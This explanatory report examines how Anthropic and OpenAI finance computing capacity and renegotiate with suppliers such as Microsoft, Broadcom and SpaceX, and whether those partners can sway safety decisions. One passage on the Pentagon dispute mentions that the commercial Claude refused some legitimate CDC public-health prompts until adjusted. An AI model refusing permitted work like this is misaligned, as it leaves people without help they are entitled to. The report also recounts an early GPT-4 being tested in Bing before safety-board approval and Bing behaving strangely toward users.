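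Other investors have also financed chips. The research group Epoch AI describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Anthropic first promised to lease the machines for five years. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, could then borrow from investors, buy the machines and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that, which lowered the interest rate on most of the borrowing.

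Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second, similar deal, worth $63 billion, in which a new entity will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom provides "residual value support" for an amount equal to the loans that have first claim on the equipment. Such support generally means the supplier covers the shortfall if the equipment turns out to be worth less than agreed.

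Broadcom is in a very different position from the provider that wrote in internal documents that it could always resell the machines. It has lent Anthropic money for rent and promised to absorb losses on the hardware. Anthropic is also one of its largest customers. Mizuho analysts expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. Broadcom would suffer badly if Anthropic failed, so it would probably show Anthropic some patience in a crisis. Lenders who rely on Broadcom for repayment have less reason to be patient.

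### Limits on investor control

The suppliers have gained very little formal say in the company from all this money. The shares described earlier, known as Class N, carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes, and caps limit how much of the company Amazon and Google can own.

Anthropic's founders and a trust, rather than its partners, control the company, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Class N shares usually become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer, but even a buyer of all of them could not outvote the founders.

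These rules stop a supplier from dismissing Anthropic's management, but not from delivering late or bargaining hard over the next contract. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, an analyst note written before the filing, PitchBook (2026) pointed out that a retreat by Amazon or Google would damage Anthropic's revenue and its shareholder base at the same time, since both companies also bring in much of its business.

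Amazon has plenty to lose from harming Anthropic, on which it recorded a gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but its stake gives it little reason to charge Anthropic less. The cap that keeps Amazon from controlling Anthropic limits that stake to 12 percent. If Amazon owns the full 12 percent and charges Anthropic an extra dollar, it loses only about 12 cents through its shares and keeps the other 88, assuming that investors value a dollar of profit equally at both companies.

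### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI has spread its purchases even more widely, and some of its suppliers have offered different terms. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as its deployment of AMD's chips grows from one gigawatt to six, and AMD's share price must also reach certain targets. AMD gets no stake in OpenAI and no share of its revenue, but the deal still rewards OpenAI for buying more from one supplier, rather like a very large volume discount.

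NVIDIA's September 2025 plan with OpenAI was closer to Amazon's deal with Anthropic. In a letter of intent, NVIDIA proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. The letter was not a final contract and did not guarantee OpenAI the money.

OpenAI's other announcements mostly give totals. In 2025 it put its agreement with the cloud company Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, and its first large contract with AWS was worth $38 billion over seven. It is also developing ten gigawatts of its own chips with Broadcom, which is helping two of the three largest American frontier labs build hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. These totals don't show how much OpenAI would owe if it used less, or on what grounds it could end the agreements. Their sum can't be reliably compared with Anthropic's $895.4 billion, because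 an announced total may include capacity that the developer can still decline.

### Circular finance or a way to pay for capacity?

Critics see these deals as circular finance that locks developers in. They argue that a supplier invests in a customer so that the customer can place large orders, the orders make both companies look more valuable, and the customer takes on obligations it would never have accepted otherwise. The FTC documents give this view some support, since at least one provider clearly wanted a long-term cloud customer. FTC staff could not tell whether developers would have obtained either capital or compute without accepting the other terms.

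Another reading is that the deals are a workable way for developers to buy computing capacity they could not otherwise afford. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Sales alone could not cover that. A year later the bill had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, which Anthropic attributed to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. When Anthropic (2026) announced its capacity deal with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief gave the company's growth as the reason for the commitment. Its annual revenue rate had risen from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in a few months.

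Compute can cost more without a long commitment. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It gave two main causes, $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. Rijo reported that the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under Anthropic's multi-year deals. A developer that refused every long commitment would be free to leave its suppliers, but it might have to buy all its compute on such terms, if it could get enough.

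However, the falling cost share is weaker evidence than it looks, because fixed costs take up a smaller share of revenue as revenue grows and a larger share if it falls. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure. If revenue fell by 30 percent and that bill stayed the same, it would spend about 83 cents of each dollar, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their spending at short notice, as Kahn pointed out, but Anthropic cannot do the same with its suppliers.

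Anthropic at least does not depend on a single supplier. It sells Claude on all three of the largest clouds, though AWS is still its main provider, according to a company statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. It can also raise money from outside its suppliers. The $4.5 billion that investors lent for TPU systems without Broadcom's backing is a small part of that deal, but it shows that some lenders would rely more directly on Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share offering in November 2026. The money does not cancel existing contracts, but it should let Anthropic negotiate the next one without needing the supplier's investment.

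On balance, the second reading better explains why Anthropic signed, and the first is right about part of what it gave up. Anthropic can still choose among suppliers for new capacity, but it has lost much of its freedom to buy less. A smaller developer is likely to do worse, because it may have only one provider, code that runs only on that provider's chips, and no prospect of selling shares to the public. It could lose both freedoms in a single deal.

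## What happened when dependent AI developers renegotiated?

When a developer asks to change a long contract, the supplier's answer depends on what the developer can offer or threaten by then, and on how much the existing contract lets the supplier veto. The public record covers two such relationships in some detail. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019, and SpaceX and Anthropic changed theirs within six months of signing it.

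### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory that needed far more compute than donations could buy, announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it. OpenAI said it would rather license some of its technology than become a product company to pay its bills. Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling that technology, and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, became its exclusive provider, so OpenAI could no longer take its computing elsewhere without Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft could expect some of its money back as cloud spending, but it accepted an unusual limit on its licence, which covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

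Microsoft and OpenAI extended their deal in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI wanted larger supercomputers and money to keep up with demand, and Microsoft promised both, in an investment that the press put at $10 billion. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and Azure remained the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's research, products and API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI had probably never been more attractive to other cloud providers, but it could not use their interest to get better terms. Moving would also have been slow, since its earlier move to Azure seems to have taken well over a year.

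Exclusivity became a problem when OpenAI wanted more machines than Microsoft would supply. In June 2024 OpenAI began to use Oracle's data centres, but only under an arrangement that made them an extension of Azure. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The same day, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, and that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure and kept its API there.

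Microsoft gave up less in January 2025 than the new wording suggests. It could still take any OpenAI order for computing capacity that it wanted and leave the rest to companies such as Oracle, which would then bear the risk of half-empty data centres. OpenAI got the capacity, but rival cloud providers had less reason to bid for its business.

Later that year OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for a much bigger change. It wanted to turn its commercial arm, which capped investors' profits, into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft had a claim on those profits and could refuse to exchange it for shares. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had said it might halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not complete the change by the end of 2025.

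Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It received 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion, after investing a little over $13 billion since 2019, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could now also serve American national security customers on any cloud and release some models for anyone to download. Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the old agreement had barred, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

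OpenAI in effect bought the freedom to use other providers by first placing a very large order with Microsoft. Six days later, it announced a $38 billion contract with AWS.

The remaining restriction was on where OpenAI could sell. In February 2026 it signed a $50 billion agreement with AWS, according to Chatly's *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity*, which raised the question of whether the deal broke Microsoft's exclusive rights. The news site index.vn reported that Microsoft might have sued. Signing with Amazon while it still had to settle with Microsoft would have been reckless for a small start-up, but Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and earned billions from it, so winning a lawsuit could have cost Microsoft a lot.

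*The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) announces the April 2026 amendment. OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage as before until 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft did not announce the percentage or the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which company gained more.

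Microsoft also remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. As index.vn points out, neither company has said what "first" means. A six-month lead might determine which cloud provider a business chooses, while a one-day lead would hardly matter.

| Agreement | Where OpenAI could run its models | Where OpenAI could sell them | Microsoft's licence |
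|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2023 | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed otherwise | Azure | Technology short of AGI |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to match | API on Azure only | Technology short of AGI |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API mostly on Azure, other products anywhere | To 2032, including AGI |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as primary partner | Anywhere, but first on Azure | To 2032, no longer exclusive |

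Microsoft's licence remains valuable without exclusivity. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI was unhappy about the sale, but years earlier, when it had much less bargaining power, it had given Microsoft the right to sell its models.

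### The clause about artificial general intelligence

The limit that Microsoft accepted in 2019 gave OpenAI unusual leverage. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could decide whether the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no vote on the board. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but have none to the new system, which would presumably be the most valuable one.

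According to Fortune, Microsoft worried that OpenAI might make the declaration too early, and the clause caused tension between the companies. OpenAI would have found it hard to carry out a threat to declare early, because it ran mostly on Microsoft's machines and Microsoft would almost certainly have gone to court. In December 2024 the press reported that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 on a much stricter test, which required systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. If so, OpenAI's board had less discretion than the public definition suggested.

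Removing even an unlikely threat can be worth a lot. Suppose Microsoft valued its access to later models at $100 billion and saw a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI early and win in court. Microsoft should then have been willing to give up as much as $10 billion in other terms to remove the clause, even if OpenAI never intended to use it. The clause was most useful to OpenAI before anyone could say whether AGI had arrived, because a declaration would have ended the bargaining and probably the partnership.

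OpenAI gave up most of this leverage in the October 2025 deal. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would also cover models developed after that. OpenAI still had a financial reason to want an early finding, because it would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Until then, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself only within limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

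The April 2026 amendment removed AGI from the revenue share terms as well. OpenAI now pays until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products ends in 2032. RTTNews reported that the companies had removed the conditions linked to AGI. Reaching AGI no longer lets OpenAI cut Microsoft off from its best models or stop paying early. Microsoft did not say what happened to the expert panel or to its own rights to research methods, so AGI may still affect those.

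### The changing contract between SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is newer and much simpler. The published terms give SpaceX no licence to Anthropic's models. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic, mostly in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, which it acquired when it bought Musk's AI company xAI.

Willison (2026) quotes the terms that SpaceX disclosed on 20 May 2026, while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the machines online. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

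Investors were soon unsure whether this was a three-year contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk called it a 180-day lease on 28 May and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk had thought that SpaceX "might need the compute back at some point", and said that the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or let the deal end. The final prospectus of 12 June roughly fits a 180-day lease, because neither side could give notice in the first three months and the notice period added another 90 days.

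By October the deal was much larger, as Cape Fear Advisors found by comparing SpaceX's prospectus with Anthropic's.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contract runs its course | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
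| Notice period for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The total grew in stages. In September, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, put the agreement's maximum at $84.5 billion. At least part of the higher monthly fee pays for extra machines, because Anthropic will owe $3.1 billion only when SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. In June, the monthly fee was about $3,850 per chip for roughly 325,000 NVIDIA chips. There is no similar figure for October, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the fee per chip has risen or fallen.

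The later notice dates gave both sides some security, since SpaceX can count on the rent until spring and Anthropic can count on the machines. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as it could. Anthropic would then pay less than $19 billion from December onwards, even at the full rate for all six months. It would pay the other $100 billion or so only if both companies chose to continue.

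### Could SpaceX cancel and charge more?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November 2026 that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to raise the rent. It could give Anthropic 90 days' notice and then offer the same machines back at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports that he based this forecast mainly on his expectation that newly elected Democratic governors would end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, for example, had campaigned for a pause on approving new data centres.

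This is hold-up in the sense explained earlier. Musk replied that the risk runs both ways, since SpaceX's income will fall if compute becomes plentiful and cheap. He said neither company should complain about how its bet turns out.

Musk is right about the price, because from 2027 both sides can in effect ask for the market rate every few months. That helps SpaceX when compute is scarce and Anthropic when it is plentiful. But ending the agreement would still disrupt Anthropic more, provided SpaceX could find new tenants quickly.

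Palihapitiya's argument therefore depends on whether SpaceX can find those tenants. While SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether it had considered publishing the Anthropic contracts. A company must publish such a contract if its business depends substantially on it. SpaceX replied on 1 June that its business did not. If the agreements ended, it said, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute for frontier AI was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

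SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since it wanted to keep the contracts private. But companies do not lightly mislead the SEC, and a shortage of chips makes the first claim plausible. Its point about the notice period may be a valid reading of the disclosure rule, but it makes little economic sense. A supplier whose largest customer can leave at three months' notice is more exposed than one whose customer must stay for three years. The original contract was worth about $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

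The contract is also now so large that SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic. Anthropic provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, citing Bloomberg. That was about $5 billion. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. To replace Anthropic's $3.1 billion, SpaceX would need more than three new customers the size of Google, or about twenty the size of Reflection. Google reportedly wants more capacity, but probably not that much at once.

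SpaceX may not find it attractive to use the machines itself either, although Musk had asked for a short contract in case the company needed them back. In June, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and Musk was sidelining some of the company's own AI projects, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

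SpaceX's construction plans support the same conclusion. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September. Musk expects 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and roughly 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Adding that much capacity in one year would leave SpaceX looking for tenants and make compute less scarce. Google and Reflection have similar exit clauses, so they would have good reason to watch how SpaceX treated its largest customer. But Deutsche Bank analysts have warned that SpaceX's projects in Texas may be late. If delays were common across the industry, SpaceX would have fewer new machines to rent out but could charge more for its existing ones.

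Doubling the rent would cost Anthropic another $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It might pay that for a few months to keep its service running, but it would have a strong reason to leave as soon as it could. An increase of perhaps 25% or 50% seems a more realistic danger than Palihapitiya's doubling or tripling, unless new construction stalls.

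Anthropic and SpaceX have both suggested that they could do without their deal. In November, Anthropic's executives reportedly told analysts that the contract would not run beyond the middle of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026). Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take all the compute back, but that the opposite might well happen. Each company would want the other to believe it could leave the deal, even if it couldn't, so these remarks are poor evidence of what either will do. Musk has also written that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but Fortune (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the contract allows this.

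### What changed the balance of power

OpenAI's position improved as other companies became able and willing to supply it with computing power. In 2019 it had few prospects of another offer like Microsoft's. By the April 2026 amendment, it had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft could no longer keep OpenAI on Azure by being the only company with enough machines.

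Microsoft had also come to need OpenAI's money. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. In the next three months it earned about $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The estimate in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026) is more striking, but it is less certain because it comes from an outside analysis of Microsoft's filings. This revenue gives Microsoft reason to hesitate before suing OpenAI or cutting it off.

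Each time OpenAI needed its permission, Microsoft still got something in return for easing one restriction: a new Azure commitment in January 2025, $250 billion of orders and a secure licence in October, and an end to its own payments in April 2026. Its consent rights stayed valuable even as OpenAI found other suppliers, because a rival cloud could provide machines but could not release OpenAI from its contract with Microsoft. OpenAI spent seven years bargaining to regain what it had signed away for its early funding.

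The published terms give SpaceX no comparable veto. It cannot stop Anthropic from buying compute elsewhere or changing its corporate form, and can only decide whether to keep renting to Anthropic and at what price. Scarcity therefore matters far more in this relationship than in Microsoft's with OpenAI. A compute shortage could determine whether SpaceX or Anthropic gives way in the spring of 2027, but it would not have given Microsoft much say over OpenAI's share structure.

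Anthropic and SpaceX changed their contract when both had reasons to agree. Anthropic was growing fast and wanted more machines, and SpaceX wanted to rent them out. The change therefore gives little evidence of how they would behave if one wanted to leave and the other could not afford to lose the contract. That has not happened yet, and the first opportunity comes in January.

In OpenAI's case, too many things changed at once to measure the effect of each separately. Between 2023 and 2026 it gained hundreds of millions of users, new investors and new suppliers, and Microsoft's finances came to depend on it. The companies have disclosed what they agreed but not what each asked for, so outsiders cannot know which threat or offer moved the other side. Microsoft dropped exclusivity in January 2025, perhaps because OpenAI could have gone elsewhere, or perhaps because Microsoft did not want to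 pay for so many data centres.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual cases. They are among the most valuable AI companies in the world, so their suppliers had strong reasons to keep them. A start-up that failed to get better terms from its cloud provider would not normally publicize it. These two cases can show that a dependent developer is sometimes able to renegotiate, but not how often smaller developers succeed.

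### Buying from several suppliers

Both labs now buy from several suppliers, which can strengthen their bargaining position even when no spare machines are available. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute a month, half for work that earns 10 a unit and half for work that earns 4. If one supplier provides everything, the lab would lose 700 by refusing to pay, so the supplier could charge up to 7 a unit. If four suppliers provide 25 units each and one demands more, the lab can move its best work to the other three and drop 25 units of the work that earns 4. It would lose only 100, so that supplier could charge at most 4 a unit.

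The lab must be able to run its best work on any of the four suppliers' machines, so Anthropic's years of work on software for different chips help it in negotiations as well as in daily use. The contracts also need to end at different times. If all four suppliers can raise prices in the same month, the lab may have to accept several of the increases, because it can't risk losing more than one or two suppliers.

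Equal shares are also hard to achieve when one supplier can deliver sooner than the rest. If the two companies recorded the rent in the same way, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX probably supplied less than half of the computing power, because short-term capacity costs more. Even so, if Anthropic lost that capacity, it would struggle to cope by dropping only its least valuable work.

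Anthropic's long contracts with its other suppliers give it something to fall back on, but less than their size suggests. It already plans to use the machines it has ordered from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they can replace SpaceX's only if they arrive early or if demand for Claude grows more slowly than expected. If demand falls short, Anthropic can safely do without SpaceX, but its minimum commitments to the other three make that outcome expensive and leave it little leverage over them.

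OpenAI, by contrast, could not use other suppliers as leverage until Microsoft let it buy from them. If its first agreement had made Azure a preferred provider instead of the exclusive one, OpenAI could have brought a rival's offer to the 2023 talks. But Microsoft might then have invested less, and in 2019 OpenAI lacked the bargaining power to insist on this.

A lab can also become its own supplier. Forlini reported that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and OpenAI has been developing chips with Broadcom. A supplier cannot take back machines that a lab owns, but they take years to plan and build. 东方财富网 considers it unlikely that Anthropic's own construction will be far along by the middle of 2027, so in its next talks with SpaceX, Anthropic will have to rely mainly on what other suppliers can deliver by then.

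## Can a supplier, investor or large customer change an AI developer's safety decisions?

So far, the bargaining has mostly been over money and computing power, but a partner might also influence whether a developer releases a model, what it lets customers do with it, and when it stops selling it. This could happen in four ways. A contract could give the partner a direct say over deployment. The partner could threaten to withdraw its money, computing power or business. Fixed payments could make it too expensive for the developer to stop selling, even if nobody asks it to continue. And the developer could avoid decisions it expects a partner to dislike.

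Influence is documented when records or admissions show that a partner's action changed a developer's safety decision. It is merely plausible when the partner had the means and a reason to change the decision but nobody has shown that it did. In some cases there is no evidence of influence, which is weak reassurance when the contracts are secret.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews new models before release, the clearest example of a partner having a direct say in a developer's safety decisions. Microsoft described the board in an October 2023 statement of its safety policies. The two companies agree on the capability levels that trigger a review, and their staff document the risks they have found and how they have dealt with them. Microsoft said the process began in 2021 and had covered models including GPT-4.

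Such a board could let an investor hold back a model that the developer wanted to release, or let the developer hold back one of the investor's products. In the best-known case, the board held back neither. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He added that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch, even after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved this only afterwards.

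Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the machines, so it probably didn't need anyone's help to start the test. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too quickly, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

The India test is documented influence, since Microsoft gave the public access to a model before the agreed review. But Microsoft bypassed a safety procedure without needing to change OpenAI's mind. No case of the board blocking a release appears to be public, so there is no evidence that Microsoft has used the board to make OpenAI more or less careful.

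OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

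### Microsoft's job offer in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time. Microsoft had no vote on the non-profit's board and almost no warning of the decision, but it had leverage through its funding. The news site Semafor reported that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised that year, and that much of the money took the form of cloud computing.

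Microsoft did not publicly threaten to withhold any of this. Late on 19 November, after talks about Altman's return failed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Within three days of Nadella's announcement, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

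Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff an excellent alternative to staying. People who resign in protest usually lose their salaries and the projects they have been working on. OpenAI's employees could have expected to keep their salaries and continue much the same work at Microsoft, which had the compute and a licence to OpenAI's models. The directors risked being left with almost no staff.

Microsoft was one of several sources of pressure on OpenAI's board. Employees and other investors had pressed for Altman's return before Microsoft offered to hire the staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have put that money at risk. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, changed sides and signed the employees' letter threatening to quit. The staff might have won without Microsoft, but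 its offer made their threat much easier to carry out and seems to have made the directors give in much sooner.

It is less clear whether the dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Microsoft had a documented influence on who ran OpenAI, but its influence on later safety decisions is only plausible. The new board kept the old board's legal power to put safety ahead of investors' returns, but its members knew that most of the directors who had defied OpenAI's staff and main investor had lost their seats.

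### Musk's claim that SpaceX could reclaim its compute

A supplier's threat can also push a developer towards more caution. On 6 May 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal for SpaceX's machines, Musk wrote on X that he had recently spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they ensured Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. Shortly afterwards he added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026) quotes both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and remarks that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

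No published contract term matches that statement. Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release. The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quoted two weeks later does not mention harm either. SpaceX left the contracts out of its filings, so the companies may have agreed to something they have not disclosed.

Such a clause would add little from 2027, when SpaceX can leave the agreement for any reason. It would matter only if it let SpaceX act before then or take the machines back in less than 90 days.

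Later in May, Musk gave a different, purely commercial reason for taking the machines back, that capacity might become "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. On 10 July, after an X user suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, he replied that he would never do so "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Star-Telegram's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. These posts probably don't bind SpaceX. The investor Gene Munster gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years and worried more about Musk changing his mind than about any particular provision, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*.

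There is no evidence that Musk's post changed a safety decision at Anthropic. Taken literally, it gives Anthropic a reason to be more careful. But a supplier that can leave without giving a reason can also leave over a safety decision that hurts its business. For example, SpaceX might object if Anthropic disclosed a serious flaw in Grok, the rival model that SpaceX develops, although leaving would mean giving up a great deal of rent.

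### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tried much harder to change Anthropic's position. The dispute is unusually well documented because it went to court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists many facts that neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of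 enforcing, and it could not directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. This is a documented case of a customer influencing a developer's safety terms, although the dropped restrictions may have mattered much less than the two it kept.

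Relaxing a safeguard for a customer can be sensible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for public health work, which requires discussing diseases.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping the two limits were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans well enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it thought Anthropic was the wrong one.

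The government's main argument was about control. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

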